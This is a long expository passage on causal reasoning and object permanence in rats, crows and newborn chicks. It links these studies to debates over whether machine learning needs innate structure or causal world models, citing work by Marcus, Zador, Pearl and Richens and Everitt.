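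Blaisdell's team had considered the objection in 2006 and replied that rats which produced the noise had no trouble pressing first and poking afterwards. The team also reported that rats pressed the lever about equally often whether or not it produced the tone, averaging 21 presses when it did and 19 when it did not. For the noise the averages were 18 and 11, also not a significant difference.

Equal totals of lever presses do not rule out response competition, because that explanation depends on when a rat presses. A rat that makes its own tone has just touched the lever when the tone begins, whereas its partner might be anywhere in the chamber. Response competition cannot be checked at all in Experiments 2a and 2b, because a programming error destroyed the lever data.

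Blaisdell and Waldmann later replied again, arguing that if pressing interferes with poking, rats that press more during the tone should poke less. They found no significant correlation in their own data or in the Cardiff data, which Dwyer gave them. But the original experiment had only 11 or 12 of its 23 rats in each condition, and in groups that small a correlation must be about 0.6 in strength to be significant. Blaisdell and Waldmann say they cannot explain why the two laboratories got different results.

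### A lever the rat already knows

Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, tried to distinguish between the explanations in three experiments. They again trained some rats on a common cause and others on a causal chain. In the first experiment, rats approached the feeder less during the critical sound when it followed a press on a new lever, whichever training they had received.

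In the second experiment, the rats learned before the test that the lever could produce the sound. A rat that reasons about causes should then be more certain that its own press explains the sound, and so expect less food. Instead, the lever no longer affected their behaviour. This is hard to explain by causal reasoning, but easy to explain if the lever had earlier distracted the rats because it was unfamiliar.

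The 2008 test used a click that was new to the rats, so they had no reason to think it caused the tone. Burgess and colleagues improved on this in their third experiment by using a cue that the rats had already learned to treat as a signal for the sound. For rats with common-cause training, this cue is a rival explanation of the sound and should reduce their expectation of food. Instead, they approached the feeder more after it than after another stimulus, and chain rats showed no such difference. A defender of causal models could answer, as Leising's team suggested, that rats treat only their own actions as rival explanations. That wouldn't explain the second experiment, where the rats did act.

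### An inhibitory link

In 2012, Munir Kutlu and Nestor Schmajuk offered an associative explanation that does not depend on the rat being busy. In their model, the lever press acquires an inhibitory association with food, so pressing lowers the expectation of food raised by the tone. The press then works like the cue with negative strength in the earlier Rescorla–Wagner calculation.

If the rat has to learn the inhibitory link between pressing the lever and food during the test, the first-trial result counts against this explanation, because the rat has not yet had a chance to learn that presses go without food. Blaisdell and Waldmann add that inhibitory links usually take about ten times as many trials as ordinary ones to affect behaviour.

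Dominic Dwyer, from the Cardiff team, and Michael Waldmann, from the original team, wrote *Beyond the information (not) given* together (Dwyer and Waldmann, 2016). They call progress on the question "painfully slow" and partly blame the way the two camps work. Researchers who believe in causal models make a new prediction, and associationists find a way to simulate it only after seeing the result. Kutlu and Schmajuk, for example, could build their explanation only after the procedure was published. Such a simulation may be correct, but it gets less credit than a prediction made in advance.

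Dwyer and Waldmann distinguish the two theories by what an animal can represent. On an associative theory, it stores traces of what it has experienced, and those traces are neither true nor false. On a causal theory, it can also represent that something may have happened without its knowledge. They discuss an experiment in which rats first learned that a light came before food, and then saw the light without food. For some rats, a metal plate covered the feeder during this second stage. Once the plate was gone, those rats expected food more than the others did, as though they had allowed for the possibility that food had come while the feeder was covered. A plate beside the feeder had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the rats were just reacting to a change in their surroundings.

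### What the training could have taught

Both sides had assumed that the 2006 training could teach a rat that the light causes both the tone and the food, but there is reason to doubt this. In training, the light led to the tone on some trials and to food on others, but never to both. A rat that learned from those trials that the light causes both would also have learned that the tone means food is not coming. Blaisdell and Waldmann accept this, but point out that rats given a small number of such trials do come to expect food after the tone.

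The other difficulty, which Bowers and Timberlake (2018) raise in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, is that the tone is evidence of food only if the rat doesn't know whether the light has flashed. During the test the light was visibly off, so a rat with the intended model should have expected no food after any tone, whether or not it had produced the tone itself.

The original team had met a version of this problem in a pilot study, where chain rats rarely poked in response to the tone when the unlit bulb was in view but poked reliably when the experimenters removed it. Blaisdell and colleagues confirmed the difference in 2009 and argued that rats distinguish a light that is off from a light they cannot check. The original team had removed the bulb before the tests in Experiments 2a and 2b, but the objection still applies to Experiment 1. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that it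 could be answered if the rats attribute the light, the tone and the food to an unseen common cause. Pressing the lever would still cut the tone off from that cause, so the same prediction would follow, but the rats would be using a different causal model from the one the researchers set out to teach.

### What the rat does before it presses

Bowers and Timberlake also repeated the core of the experiment with 20 female rats, ten in each group. Earlier studies had counted responses in ten-second blocks, starting when the tone began. Bowers and Timberlake recorded every tenth of a second throughout the test, and measured time with the nose in the feeder, contact with the lever, and presence at the far wall.

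As before, rats that had produced the tone spent less time in the feeder during it than their partners did (p = 0.003). But in the ten seconds before the tone, the same rats had spent more time in the feeder than their partners (p = 0.003). Neither discounting the tone nor being stuck at the lever would explain this earlier difference.

The rats that produced the tone also kept working the lever, and they were at the far wall at least as much as their partners. Response competition does not easily explain this, because a lever that keeps a rat from a feeder a few centimetres away should also keep it from the other end of the chamber. The result is also hard to reconcile with the causal account. If the rats expected less food, they should have been less interested in feeding, yet they kept working the lever, and hungry rats often grab or bite a lever as they would prey.

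Bowers and Timberlake think that pressing the lever is one step in a feeding sequence, in which a hungry rat roams, searches likely places such as the feeder, and then seizes something. A rat that presses the lever has just passed the peak of its searching and started to seize, and the apparatus sounds the tone at that moment. Its partner hears the tone at a random point in its own sequence, usually while searching.

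Their best evidence comes from the partners. These rats sometimes touched their levers too, with no effect. Their visits to the feeder still rose before the contact, dropped below the usual level, and rose again. So the drop occurs even when the rat has made no tone to discount.

The researchers fitted curves for each explanation to the feeder data. The feeding-sequence curve had a squared error of 2.35, against 37 to 50 for the curves based on reduced expectation or response competition. It had five adjustable parameters and the others had one to three, but it still fit best after a penalty for the extra parameters. The study was small, with a median of five self-made tones per rat. It also left out the noise and the chain, so it doesn't show why producing the noise made no difference in 2006. Bowers and Timberlake argue that a sound paired directly with food produces stronger conditioning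 than one linked through a light, so the comparison was confounded.

Three laboratories have found that rats visit the feeder less during a sound they have just produced. The finding is solid but is weak evidence of causal reasoning, since a busy rat or a rat at the end of a feeding sequence would do the same. The evidence specific to causes is that pressing the lever makes no difference to feeder visits when the sound leads to food. That result comes from one laboratory, with a borderline statistical test, and the Cardiff team found the opposite. None of this shows that rats cannot tell seeing from doing. Bowers and Timberlake say that their own result does not show it either, and that a causal description of the rats' behaviour remains possible in principle. An experiment with both controls, continuous recording and an action that is not part of feeding would come closer to an answer.

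### From expecting to acting

An animal that understands that a noise brings food, and finds a lever that makes the noise, should press the lever. The hungry rats in the 2006 experiment did not press significantly more for the noise, which had always come with food, than for the tone. Blaisdell and colleagues think the test may have been too weak to show a preference, because the rats had only 24 pairings of noise and food, and animals typically need 120 or more before they will work for a sound. But Blaisdell and Waldmann also take seriously the possibility that rats keep what they learn by watching separate from what they use when they act.

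Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, tested this step in New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, and in 24-month-old children. Both groups had the same clear plastic box, with a reward on a small platform inside, meat for the crows and a marble for the children. A block falling on the platform made it turn and drop the reward through an opening in the base.

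On observation trials, the block sat on a ledge inside the box with a second reward attached. When the animal or child reached for this reward, the block fell onto the platform and both rewards came out. The subjects had caused the fall by accident and had only watched what the block did next. On test trials, the block lay in front of the box. To get the reward, subjects had to pick up the block and push it through the one hole of six that was above the platform. No one had taught them to do this.

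Sixteen of the 22 children succeeded within 20 trials, half of which were tests. None of the five crows succeeded in 100 test trials each, although each also had 100 observation trials and got the meat on every one. At first, all five crows touched the block on the test trials, and three picked it up and dropped it. By the end they ignored it.

Crows can make the necessary movements. The researchers trained three others step by step, first to push the block off the ledge, then to flip it in from a ramp, then to lift it from the floor. All three learned, taking about 112 trials on average. A crow can therefore learn the behaviour if each step brings food, as association requires.

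The comparison between the crows and the children is uneven. An adult encouraged the children to get the ball, and they sat on a carer's lap, while the crows were wild birds caught shortly before. The researchers also left out 15 other children, mostly because the block or ball stuck or because the child reached into the box. A crow that drops a block near the box and gets nothing has reason to give up, so the crows may have failed some test trials because they had learned that those trials never brought a reward. In *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015) called the conclusion premature, citing flaws in the method and the theory.

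The dispute is partly about an earlier experiment by von Bayern and others. Crows that had pushed a platform down with their beaks to get food later dropped stones on it when it was out of reach. Taylor and colleagues reply that those crows had felt the contact themselves, so they had not learned about the platform by observation alone. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, a later study of crows dropping stones, gives two explanations other than an understanding of causes. The crows may have been trying to reach further with the stone and let go when it proved too short, or they may have learned that contact with the platform brings food, whatever makes the contact. Taylor (2020) reviewed the research on this species and concluded that evidence was growing against any ability to reason about unobservable causes.

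Two-year-olds don't fully have this ability either. In an experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, which Blaisdell and Waldmann cite, toddlers who had seen one event follow another used that link to bring about the second event only if they had seen a person start the first. According to Taylor and colleagues, children can do this from about the age of four even when no person started the first event.

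## What chicks know about objects before they have seen any, since 2011

The dogs, rats and crows in these experiments all had past experience, so a defender of association can say they had already learned whatever they seemed to know. That explanation fails if an animal shows the ability before it has had the relevant experience. Some writers on AI argue that evolution supplies what learning lacks, and animals support that argument only if they start life knowing something about objects.

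An ability that appears early may still come from experience. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes ducklings that prefer the calls of their own species because they heard their own calls in the egg. Experience before hatching is much harder to control than experience after it.

### Choosing everything a chick sees

In **controlled rearing**, the experimenter chooses everything a newborn animal sees. Chicks suit the method because they walk and feed themselves soon after hatching. Monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, and *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* points out that the parent becomes part of what the newborn sees. Raising rodents in the dark doesn't solve the problem, because their visual cortex then doesn't mature normally.

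A young chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it meets and follows it around, which biologists call **imprinting**. In nature the object is usually the mother hen, but a shape on a screen also works. When the object disappears, the chick tries to rejoin it, so experimenters can run hiding tests without food rewards.

The psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues have automated the procedure. The eggs hatch in darkness, and an experimenter wearing night-vision goggles carries each chick to its own box, 66 cm by 42 cm, with a monitor at each end. The food is grain because a heap of grain does not hold together like an object. Cameras track the chick day and night and a computer runs the tests, so no one is present to give the chick cues the way Clever Hans's questioners did.

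### Screens that could not hide the object

Early results with chicks were mixed. In 1973 Etienne showed six-day-old chicks a mealworm that disappeared behind one of two screens, and on the first trial they did not necessarily choose the right one. But Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) tested chicks that had to make a detour to reach their goal, and concluded that chicks could represent where an object was after losing sight of it.

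Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, tested whether chicks also know which screens can hide an object. They raised each chick alone with a small object and let it get used to rejoining the object behind either of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chick faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant, only one of which could have concealed the object. The chicks consistently chose that screen, even if they had never been able to touch or peck the object.

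The chicks had already found the object behind screens, but those screens were identical, so nothing in the training linked an object's size to the size of its hiding place. Völter's pet dogs could have learned that link at home.

*Arithmetic in newborn chicks* reports a harder test. The chicks saw one group of objects go behind one screen and a different number go behind another. The experimenters then moved some of the objects from one screen to the other, one at a time and in full view. The chicks went to the screen that hid more objects at the end, regardless of the direction of the first and last movements. They could not have done this just by going to where something last moved, which explains many of the dogs' mistakes. But because the chicks saw every transfer, the test did not require the inference that Piaget's invisible displacement does.

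### A world in which hidden objects jump

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks for four days with one virtual object and nothing that could hide it. They then gave each chick hundreds of trials of two kinds. In one, the object moved behind one of two screens. In the other, a screen moved to the middle, covered the object and returned to its place with the object still behind it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes while cameras measured how long the chick spent near each screen.

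All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the correct screen when the object moved by itself, and seven of the eight did so when the screen carried it. The preference was weak in the second minute. Doré's dogs also did well with a moving screen if its earlier position stayed empty, as it did here.

In the second experiment, another eight chicks spent four days watching an object go behind one of two screens and reappear when both screens dropped. Four of them always saw the object where it had gone, while the other four always saw it behind the opposite screen, as if it had moved across unseen. Each group saw thousands of these events. In the test, the screens stayed up.

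The jump was perfectly predictable, so a learner that followed the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the side of disappearance as its cue, would have come to expect the object on the opposite side. But all eight chicks spent more of the first minute at the screen where the object had vanished, including the four for which that screen had always been wrong. Those four generalised badly and would have done better with simple association. They are therefore very unlikely to have learned their expectation from what they saw after hatching.

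It is less clear exactly what the chicks expected. A chick could choose this screen without representing anything behind it, by following its object until it vanished and then waiting at that spot. The moving-screen trials count against this explanation, but a chick could instead follow whatever last covered the object, much as dogs seem to search near the last box a container visited. With only four chicks in each group, the experiment also could not detect a modest difference between the two ways of rearing.

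Experience does affect object permanence in other ways. Wood and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which chicks reared with an object that jumped about in plain view did worse on hiding tests. So impossible movement seems to impair object permanence only when chicks can see it. Human infants can be more flexible, at least about support. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* describes babies of four and a half months who stopped treating an impossible support as unusual after seeing the hidden hand that held the object up.

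### Giving a machine the chick's view

Wood's group has also compared chicks with machines on another ability, recognising an object from a new angle. In 2013 Wood reported on 35 chicks that had each spent a week with a single object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks then chose between that object and an unfamiliar one across 12 ranges of view, 11 of them new. They did well, even though changing the angle could alter the image more than changing the object did. Wood concluded that newborn brains contain powerful machinery for recognising objects.

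Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested that conclusion by building a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine. A virtual agent moved around it, turning its head, while a camera recorded what it saw. They collected up to 80,000 images for each rearing condition, which they equate to about four hours of a chick's visual experience, and trained neural networks on these images alone, without labels. They then froze the networks, trained a simple classifier on the networks' output to distinguish the two objects, and tested it on views that were not in its training data.

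Some of the networks learned from the order of the images. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, set out the rule for a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to which. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, its code, and training adjusts the network to reduce

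loss = −log [ (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the frame's code is to the codes of the next two frames, which together cover about 0.3 seconds. The sum runs over all the other frames in the training batch, including those two, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. Suppose there are two following frames and four unrelated ones, all with a similarity of 0.9. The fraction is then 2/6 and the loss is 1.10. If the similarity of the unrelated frames falls to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.34. Training therefore makes the codes of successive views similar and separates them from the codes of other views.

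This is association applied to images. It works because whatever is in view now is usually still in view a moment later. The designers built in that assumption, which is much weaker than knowledge of objects.

Other networks start with more structure. In a convolutional network, each unit responds to a small part of the image, and the network applies the same detectors across the whole image. The 2024 comparison tested how well networks with this structure performed before training, on a task where guessing would score 50%.

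| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The deepest network could do much of the task before it was trained on views of the chamber, and training added only about four points. The smaller networks started lower and gained far more, so built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other. Most of the vision transformers, which lack this built-in spatial structure, matched or beat the chicks after training. In the 2023 study, however, a convolutional network with the same time-based objective did 7.3 percentage points better.

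Wood, who co-wrote both the 2013 and 2024 papers, changed his mind. The later paper replaces inborn machinery for recognising objects with general machinery for learning over time. The simulations show that such machinery could be enough, not that chicks use it. The classifier also saw labelled examples, which no chick receives, from as many as 11 of the 12 ranges of view. Pandey and colleagues partly answered this objection by training the classifier on a single range, and the networks still did better than chance.

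*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* found that chicks could recognise ordinary virtual objects but not line drawings of them. According to *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, transformers trained on line drawings also failed, while convolutional networks succeeded. The convolutional networks' extra built-in structure let them do something chicks could not, so they resembled chicks less than the transformers did.

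In the other comparison, the chicks did better than the machines. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (2024) reports that chicks raised with one object on one background recognised it on new backgrounds. Artificial agents gathered their own images in a virtual copy of the chamber, but none solved the task, because what they learned about the object was tied to its background. Both the task and the way of collecting data had changed since the earlier comparison, so it is hard to say which change caused the failure.

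A network therefore seems to need little built in, beyond a way of linking successive views, to recognise an object from new sides. The researchers did not test the networks on hidden objects, so these experiments leave the question of object permanence open. Other researchers have since looked for object permanence in much larger models trained on video.

### Experience inside the egg

Before a chick hatches, waves of activity sweep across its retina without any light. Wood and colleagues note that the waves have edges, hold together and move along connected paths, as objects do. They suggest that a chick whose brain learns from the waves, and then loses some of its ability to change, could hatch with a fixed expectation that things move continuously. On this account, the chick learns the expectation from data that its own nervous system produces.

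In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested part of this idea by training transformers on simulated retinal waves, using settings based on recordings from chicks. The early layers became sensitive to edges, and the later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour. Each layer also drew on a wider area of the image than the one before, as happens in newborn visual systems. None of this appeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

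Pandey and colleagues infer that genes need no central role in organising the visual system. Genes must still build a retina that makes waves and a brain that learns from them, so the result changes the role of inheritance more than it rules one out. Detecting edges and shapes is also very different from expecting a hidden object to persist. In a 2026 conference talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood describes the group's current view as general-purpose networks combined with bodies specialised for particular tasks.

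### From chicks to dogs

Chicks do best when they are looking for the object they have imprinted on. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on domestic chickens, notes that they pass some but not all tests with fully hidden objects and often do better when the goal is social. A chick that loses its mother may die, so natural selection would have strongly favoured chicks that could find her. A dog looking for a biscuit has no comparable drive. Wood and colleagues say it is not yet known whether animals that mature more slowly share the chicks' expectation.

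*Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks* (Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara, 2010) reports the result closest to causal reasoning, which object permanence does not require. Chicks with no visual experience preferred an object that moved by itself to one that moved because something had touched it. Unlike the dogs in Völter and Huber's collision experiment, these chicks had never seen objects collide. The preference would help a chick find a hen, but it doesn't require the chick to think of the contact as the cause of the movement, or to predict what its own push would do.

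Nobody can raise puppies in the same way, because they are blind for about their first two weeks and depend on their mother for longer. In 1994, Gagnon and Doré tested puppies of different ages and found that they could solve visible displacements by about eight weeks, but invisible ones only many months later. By eight weeks a puppy has already watched its mother and littermates go out of sight many times, so learning could explain this timetable as well as maturation could.

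## The argument that learning from data alone cannot match animals, 2016 to 2026

Chicks reared where nothing could hide an object still waited beside the right screen when their object disappeared. Some researchers think that abilities like this show what machine learning lacks. One of them is the psychologist Gary Marcus. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites newborn chicks that seem to recognise faces and to tell living movement from other movement, and thinks that AI may need a good deal of inborn machinery too. The argument from animals to machines has four steps:

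1. Animals cope with circumstances that differ from those they learned from.
2. They cope because they represent objects and what causes what.
3. A learner cannot acquire such representations from data alone.
4. Machines that learn from data alone will therefore fail where animals succeed.

Even if the argument's other claims are true, its conclusion follows only if machines need a causal model to cope with change, and they might not. Supporters also disagree about what machines lack. Some want inborn knowledge, others want machines that act as well as watch, and a few object mainly to learning from text.

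### How well animals cope with change

Animals generalise well in some tasks and badly in others. Chicks chose the only screen that could have hidden their object, but dogs that could pull a straight string failed when the string was at an angle, and Morgan's terrier never learned to use the direction of a throw. An argument based only on the successes will overestimate what a machine has to match.

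The evidence that animals represent objects is also much stronger than the evidence that they represent causes. Dogs remember where a hidden toy is, but their behaviour with cups, strings and tubes is not strong evidence that they have a causal model. Researchers still disagree about why rats visit the feeder less after pressing a lever.

Even good generalisation need not come from a causal model. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, published in 2016, Magnus Enquist, Johan Lind and Stefano Ghirlanda showed how much a simple rule can achieve if animals learn the value of situations as well as of actions. Suppose an animal in situation S does B and then finds itself in situation S′. Two numbers change:

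Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here v is the value of doing B in S, w is the learned value of a situation, u is its inborn value (such as the taste of food), and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose Morgan's terrier is at the garden gate, α is 0.5, and getting into the road has an inborn value of 1. The first time the dog happens to lift the latch, the open gate has no value yet, so lifting the latch gains none. But walking through the gate leads to the road, so the value of the open gate rises to 0.5. The second time, lifting the latch leads to an open gate worth 0.5, so the value of lifting the latch rises to 0.25.

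In this way an animal can learn a long sequence of actions of which only the last brings a reward. Enquist and his colleagues concluded that such learning, together with inborn tendencies, may explain the behaviour of most or all non-human animals. If they are right, animal behaviour is not evidence against learning by association. But these animals learn from the results of their own actions, which a program trained only on text or video doesn't do. The rule also doesn't easily explain how an animal responds correctly to an arrangement it has never met, as the chicks did with unequal screens. Enquist and his colleagues would have to attribute that to inborn tendencies, and many supporters of the argument would agree.

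### Start-up software and inborn knowledge

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts recognising patterns with building models. A program that recognises patterns finds features that go with a label or a reward. A learner that builds models uses them to explain what it sees, imagine what else could have happened, and plan. Lake and colleagues think that human thought is mainly model-building and that infants have "start-up software" for it, meaning a basic grasp of physics, such as that objects persist and are solid, and of what other people want. People can then learn a new task quickly, because the same physics applies.

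They emphasise that start-up software is present early, and leave open whether infants inherit it or learn it. They expect that future neural networks could acquire such abilities from experience with related tasks. They therefore criticise how machines learned in 2016 without ruling out that a machine could learn what an infant knows.

Marcus goes further, describing the mind as a function of four things, cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where a is inborn algorithms, r is inborn formats for representing things, k is inborn knowledge and e is experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a. In a debate at New York University in 2017, he listed ten abilities that a machine might need from the start, including causality and representations of objects. His opponent, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), answered that none of the ten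 had to be inborn.

Marcus's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself. He points out that its makers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supplied the rules, the layout of the board and a method for searching through moves and replies, though they described the program as starting from a blank slate. They also gave it convolutional layers and a way to exploit the board's symmetry, which they left out of the chess version. He adds that LeCun himself, in early work on convolutional networks, wrote that generalisation improves as designers build in more knowledge.

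This is good evidence that built-in structure helps with board games, but not that a machine needs inborn knowledge of objects or causes. Marcus concedes that his positive case is the weaker part of his argument. As far as he knew, nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of inborn knowledge that help across many tasks.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends the other side in his 2023 book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. He argues that empiricists such as Hume accepted that the mind has general faculties, such as memory, imagination and attention, and denied only that people have inborn ideas about particular subjects. By this standard, a network with a built-in memory is consistent with empiricism. Buckner's view would probably allow some of Marcus's ten items, such as the ability to weigh costs against benefits, but probably not an inborn representation of objects.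 The simulations of newborn chicks support Buckner on recognising objects, but they left out hidden objects, where the case for inborn knowledge in chicks is strongest.

### How much evolution has already learned

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, attributes the difference between animals and machines to the genome. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months to get as many answers as a network trained on more than ten million labelled pictures. Children don't learn this way, and other animals have even less time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring.

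The human genome cannot list that wiring one connection at a time. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections in total. Specifying where one connection goes takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, so it is too small by a factor of about 600,000. It must instead hold rules for wiring a brain, and Zador suspects that this limit is useful because it favours rules general enough to work in many situations. A follow-up by his group, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, reports that a similar limit pushes artificial networks towards simple circuits that they can reuse.

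Evolution produced these rules by selecting among enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Zador describes this selection as another way to extract regularities from the world, and says that training a network has to do the work of both evolution and a lifetime's learning. This weakens the argument against machines, because if a species acquired its expectations about objects from the experience of its ancestors, data can supply them, though perhaps not within one animal's lifetime.

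Marcus considers this one of the weakest replies he has heard. If all change over time counts as learning, he argues, then rock formations learn too. He regards evolution as a way of building knowledge into animals, and recommends building it into machines too. But evolution, unlike erosion, keeps what works and so accumulates information about the world. Much of this disagreement is over the word "learning", and the rest is about whether the data available to a machine contain as much information about objects and causes as the history of a species.

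Two computer scientists had a similar dispute in the autumn of 2025. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He argued that a squirrel learns what happens when it acts, whereas a language model learns what a person would say next. He was not asking for inborn knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, replied in a short essay that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, too soon to have learned by trial and error. He argued that engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train networks on text as a crude substitute. Karpathy called the results "ghosts" because they imitate what people have written.

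He thought that ghosts might stay as different from animals as aeroplanes are from birds. Zador had used the same comparison in 2019, but to argue that a machine meant to do what people do will need a brain-like design. An aeroplane is faster than a bird and carries more, but it can't dive into water to catch a fish. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because engineers may want a machine that matches people at some tasks and uses quite different methods.

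### What observation leaves open

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argues that nobody can infer the effects of actions from passive observation alone, however much data they have. His objection does not concern inheritance. Children learn such effects by playing with things, he writes, and planning programs learn them by trying out the actions available to them.

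In *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie (2018) imagine a program called Charlie that sets prices in a drugstore. Charlie finds that past changes in the price of toothpaste made no difference to sales, so it raises the price, and sales fall. Sales had held steady before because the previous manager changed prices only when competitors did. Charlie had good data on those past changes, but none on what happens when one shop changes its price alone.

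The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, makes the point general. Let M be a causal model, and let P(v; M) be the probability of each combination of events v when nobody interferes. For almost every M there is a rival model M′ such that

P(v; M) = P(v; M′) for every v, but P(y | do(x); M) ≠ P(y | do(x); M′) for some x and y.

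The two earlier models of the light, the tone and the food are such a pair. They fit the same table but give 0.135 and 0.475 for the chance of food after someone presses the button. "Almost every" means that a causal model picked at random would have zero chance of being an exception. More computing power doesn't help, because the answer isn't in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an old slogan, "no causes-in, no causes-out", which means that causal conclusions require causal assumptions.

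Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, show why a larger data set doesn't cure the problem. Students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but it would be foolish to advise struggling students to work less, since able students both finish sooner and do better. Suppose marks depend on hours of study x and on an unmeasured aptitude z, so that y = βx + δz + ε, where ε is random noise. A straight-line fit of y on x alone gives a slope of about

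β + δ × Cov(x, z) / Var(x).

Suppose an extra hour of study raises a student's mark by 2, each step of aptitude raises it by 10, and students average half a step less aptitude for each extra hour they study. A line fitted to marks against hours alone has a slope of 2 + 10 × (−0.5) = −3, so studying appears to lower marks. Data from another million students would only bring the estimate closer to −3.

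The theorem applies to animals as much as to machines. A dog that only watched events and assumed nothing about causes would face the same limit as a network in that position. Animals and machines can both escape the limit by acting or by inheriting useful assumptions, and a language model can also draw on reports of actions in text.

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie put most animals on the lowest of the three levels, beside the learning machines of the time. Their example is an owl that works out where a rat will be a moment later. They allow that a few species reach the second level, and would accept tool use as a sign of it if the animal designed the tool for a purpose rather than just picking it up or copying it. In their newspaper essay they put Pavlov's dogs on the lowest level too. Pearl contrasts people with everything else and doesn't use most animals as models for machines,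 so dogs' poor results with strings and tubes fit his argument. Those results count against the idea that machines fall short of dogs because dogs understand causes.

### Changes that training removes

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, hold up animals as a standard for machines and attribute the animals' advantage to the data they use. Animals rely heavily on their own interventions, on changes in circumstances and on the order in which events happen. Researchers in machine learning usually treat these as a nuisance. They collect independent examples from the same source, and some shuffle an agent's experiences before training on them. A system trained this way may do very well on similar examples and badly elsewhere. Schölkopf and colleagues cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease whose accuracy depended on social and economic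 conditions in Thai clinics.

A learner that never acts can still discover causes by observing what happens when circumstances change. Suppose one year a factory sells a bad batch of barometers that read too low, but storms are as common as usual. In another year there are more storms, and low readings become more common. An observer who compares the two years has good reason to think that the weather moves the barometer and not the other way round. The observer couldn't make this comparison if the records were mixed together without dates. Video therefore offers more than a shuffled collection of pictures, provided the learner can use the order of events and notice when conditions change.

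Schölkopf and colleagues also expect most changes to affect only a few mechanisms at a time. An agent that represented each mechanism separately could adjust the affected parts and keep the rest, as a driver on an icy road has to relearn braking but not navigating. They don't claim to know how a machine would acquire such a representation. In their comparison of model types, they mark purely statistical models as learnable from data and put a question mark beside causal ones.

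### What an adaptable agent must know

The argument from animals assumes that a machine needs a causal model to cope with change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that this is true under certain conditions. Any agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data, regardless of the agent's design or training.

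An agent's regret, δ, is the average payoff of the best possible decision rule minus the average payoff of the agent's own rule, so lower regret means the agent copes better with a change. A change is an intervention on the environment, such as fixing one variable at a chosen value, or doing so with some probability. The agent knows which change has happened but cannot retrain.

The proof presents the agent with many different changes to its environment and records where its choices switch. In the example of the light, the tone and the food, suppose that an agent bets on whether food will come and wins a point if it is right. It should bet on food whenever the chance of food is above a half. Now somebody tells the agent that the light will be on and that they will take away any food with probability r. The chance of food is then 0.9(1 − r), which drops below a half when r passes 0.444, so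 an optimal agent changes its bet there. An observer who knows nothing about the light can calculate the original chance of food from the switching point: 0.5 / (1 − 0.444) = 0.9. If the original chance of food, p, is below a half, the announcer can instead add food with probability r, and the agent switches at r = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p).

| Announced change | Chance of food if nobody adds or removes any | Value of r at which the agent switches |
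|---|---|---|
| Light forced on | 0.9 | 0.444 (food removed) |
| Light forced off | 0.05 | 0.474 (food added) |
| Light and tone left alone | 0.135 | 0.422 (food added) |
| Tone forced on | 0.135 | 0.422 (food added) |

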